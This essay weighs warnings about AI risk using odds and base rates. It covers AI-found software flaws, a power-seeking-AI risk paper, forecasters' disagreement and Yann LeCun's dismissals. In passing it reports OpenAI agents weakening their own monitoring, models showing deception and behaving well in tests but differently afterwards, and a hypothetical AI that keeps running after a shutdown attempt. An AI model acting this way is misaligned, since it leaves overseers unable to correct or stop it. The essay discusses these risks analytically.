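In April 2026 Anthropic warned that AI's ability to find software flaws could help attackers. Mazur's 58%, or odds of 1.38 to 1, is only a rough starting point because it comes from health warnings. Attackers were already using AI, and among the digital cases, misuse that had already begun had a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Multiplying 1.38 by 2.7 gives odds of 3.7 to 1, or a 79% chance that the warning proves accurate. The range is 65 to 88%, counting only the uncertainty in Mazur's figure.

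This estimate is that attackers will do real, though not necessarily enormous, damage with flaws that AI finds. So far they have exploited only a small share of the new flaws. Anthropic's statements add little evidence because it has an interest in the matter, but independent companies count the flaws and the attacks.

Helping defenders repair flaws early is easy to justify because it costs far less than the damage from a hijacked hospital or power company. Keeping AI models that can find these flaws from the public for years is harder to justify because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, defenders also need AI to find flaws, and determined attackers can train their own.

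*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that people could lose control of AI systems that seek power, and puts the chance of this causing an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. The first version, from 2021, estimated about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six claims, including that people will have strong incentives to build such systems.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in this method. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps lowers the final estimate. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%. The paper also notes that a catastrophe could happen in a way these steps don't cover, which would make its estimate too low.

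No base rate is available here, so warnings about AI have to be judged by the mechanism they describe. Narayanan and Kapoor think a dangerous system would be caught early. In their example, nobody would give a more important job to a robot that broke traffic laws because it had been told to fetch paperclips quickly. Their argument is convincing for clumsy systems, but less so for one that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can solve. The cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring make part of the mechanism behind the warnings more plausible, but they were far less serious than a catastrophe.

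The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to settle the disagreement by bringing together 22 people from both sides. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but they expected one of the best to close only about a twentieth of it.

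The table shows how this disagreement affects the most that a precaution could cost and still be worthwhile, if it halved the risk. The estimates cover slightly different disasters and dates.

| Estimate | Probability | Highest worthwhile cost, as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 20% | 10% |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus, extinction from AI | 3% | 1.5% |
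| Sceptical group | 0.12% | 0.06% |

Cutting a 0.12% risk that all eight billion people alive will die to 0.06% would save 4.8 million lives on average. Both groups therefore have reason to support cheap measures that would reduce the risk, such as better testing. They can still reasonably disagree about stopping AI development, which would cost far more, and about whether any known measure would halve the risk.

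In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports his earlier arguments that any advanced AI would need a data centre, which has an off switch, and that developers would not build a system they found to be unsafe.

The first reason, that the system can be switched off, is a fact about how it works, and the best past dismissals rested on facts of this kind. But an off switch helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and is willing to turn off a system that customers may depend on. The second reason relies on companies to hold back, and past dismissals that relied on good behaviour held up poorly.

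LeCun was wrong about what language models could learn, but that was a claim about ability, and the correct dismissals of AI warnings were about harm. His record is therefore a poor guide to whether he is right about extinction. He also gave no date or probability, so nobody can score his dismissal. It would be easier to test if he predicted, for example, that before 2035 no AI system would keep running for a day after its developer tried to shut it down.

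LeCun also says that talk of doom is making some high school students depressed. That is also a warning, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that social media harms teenagers.
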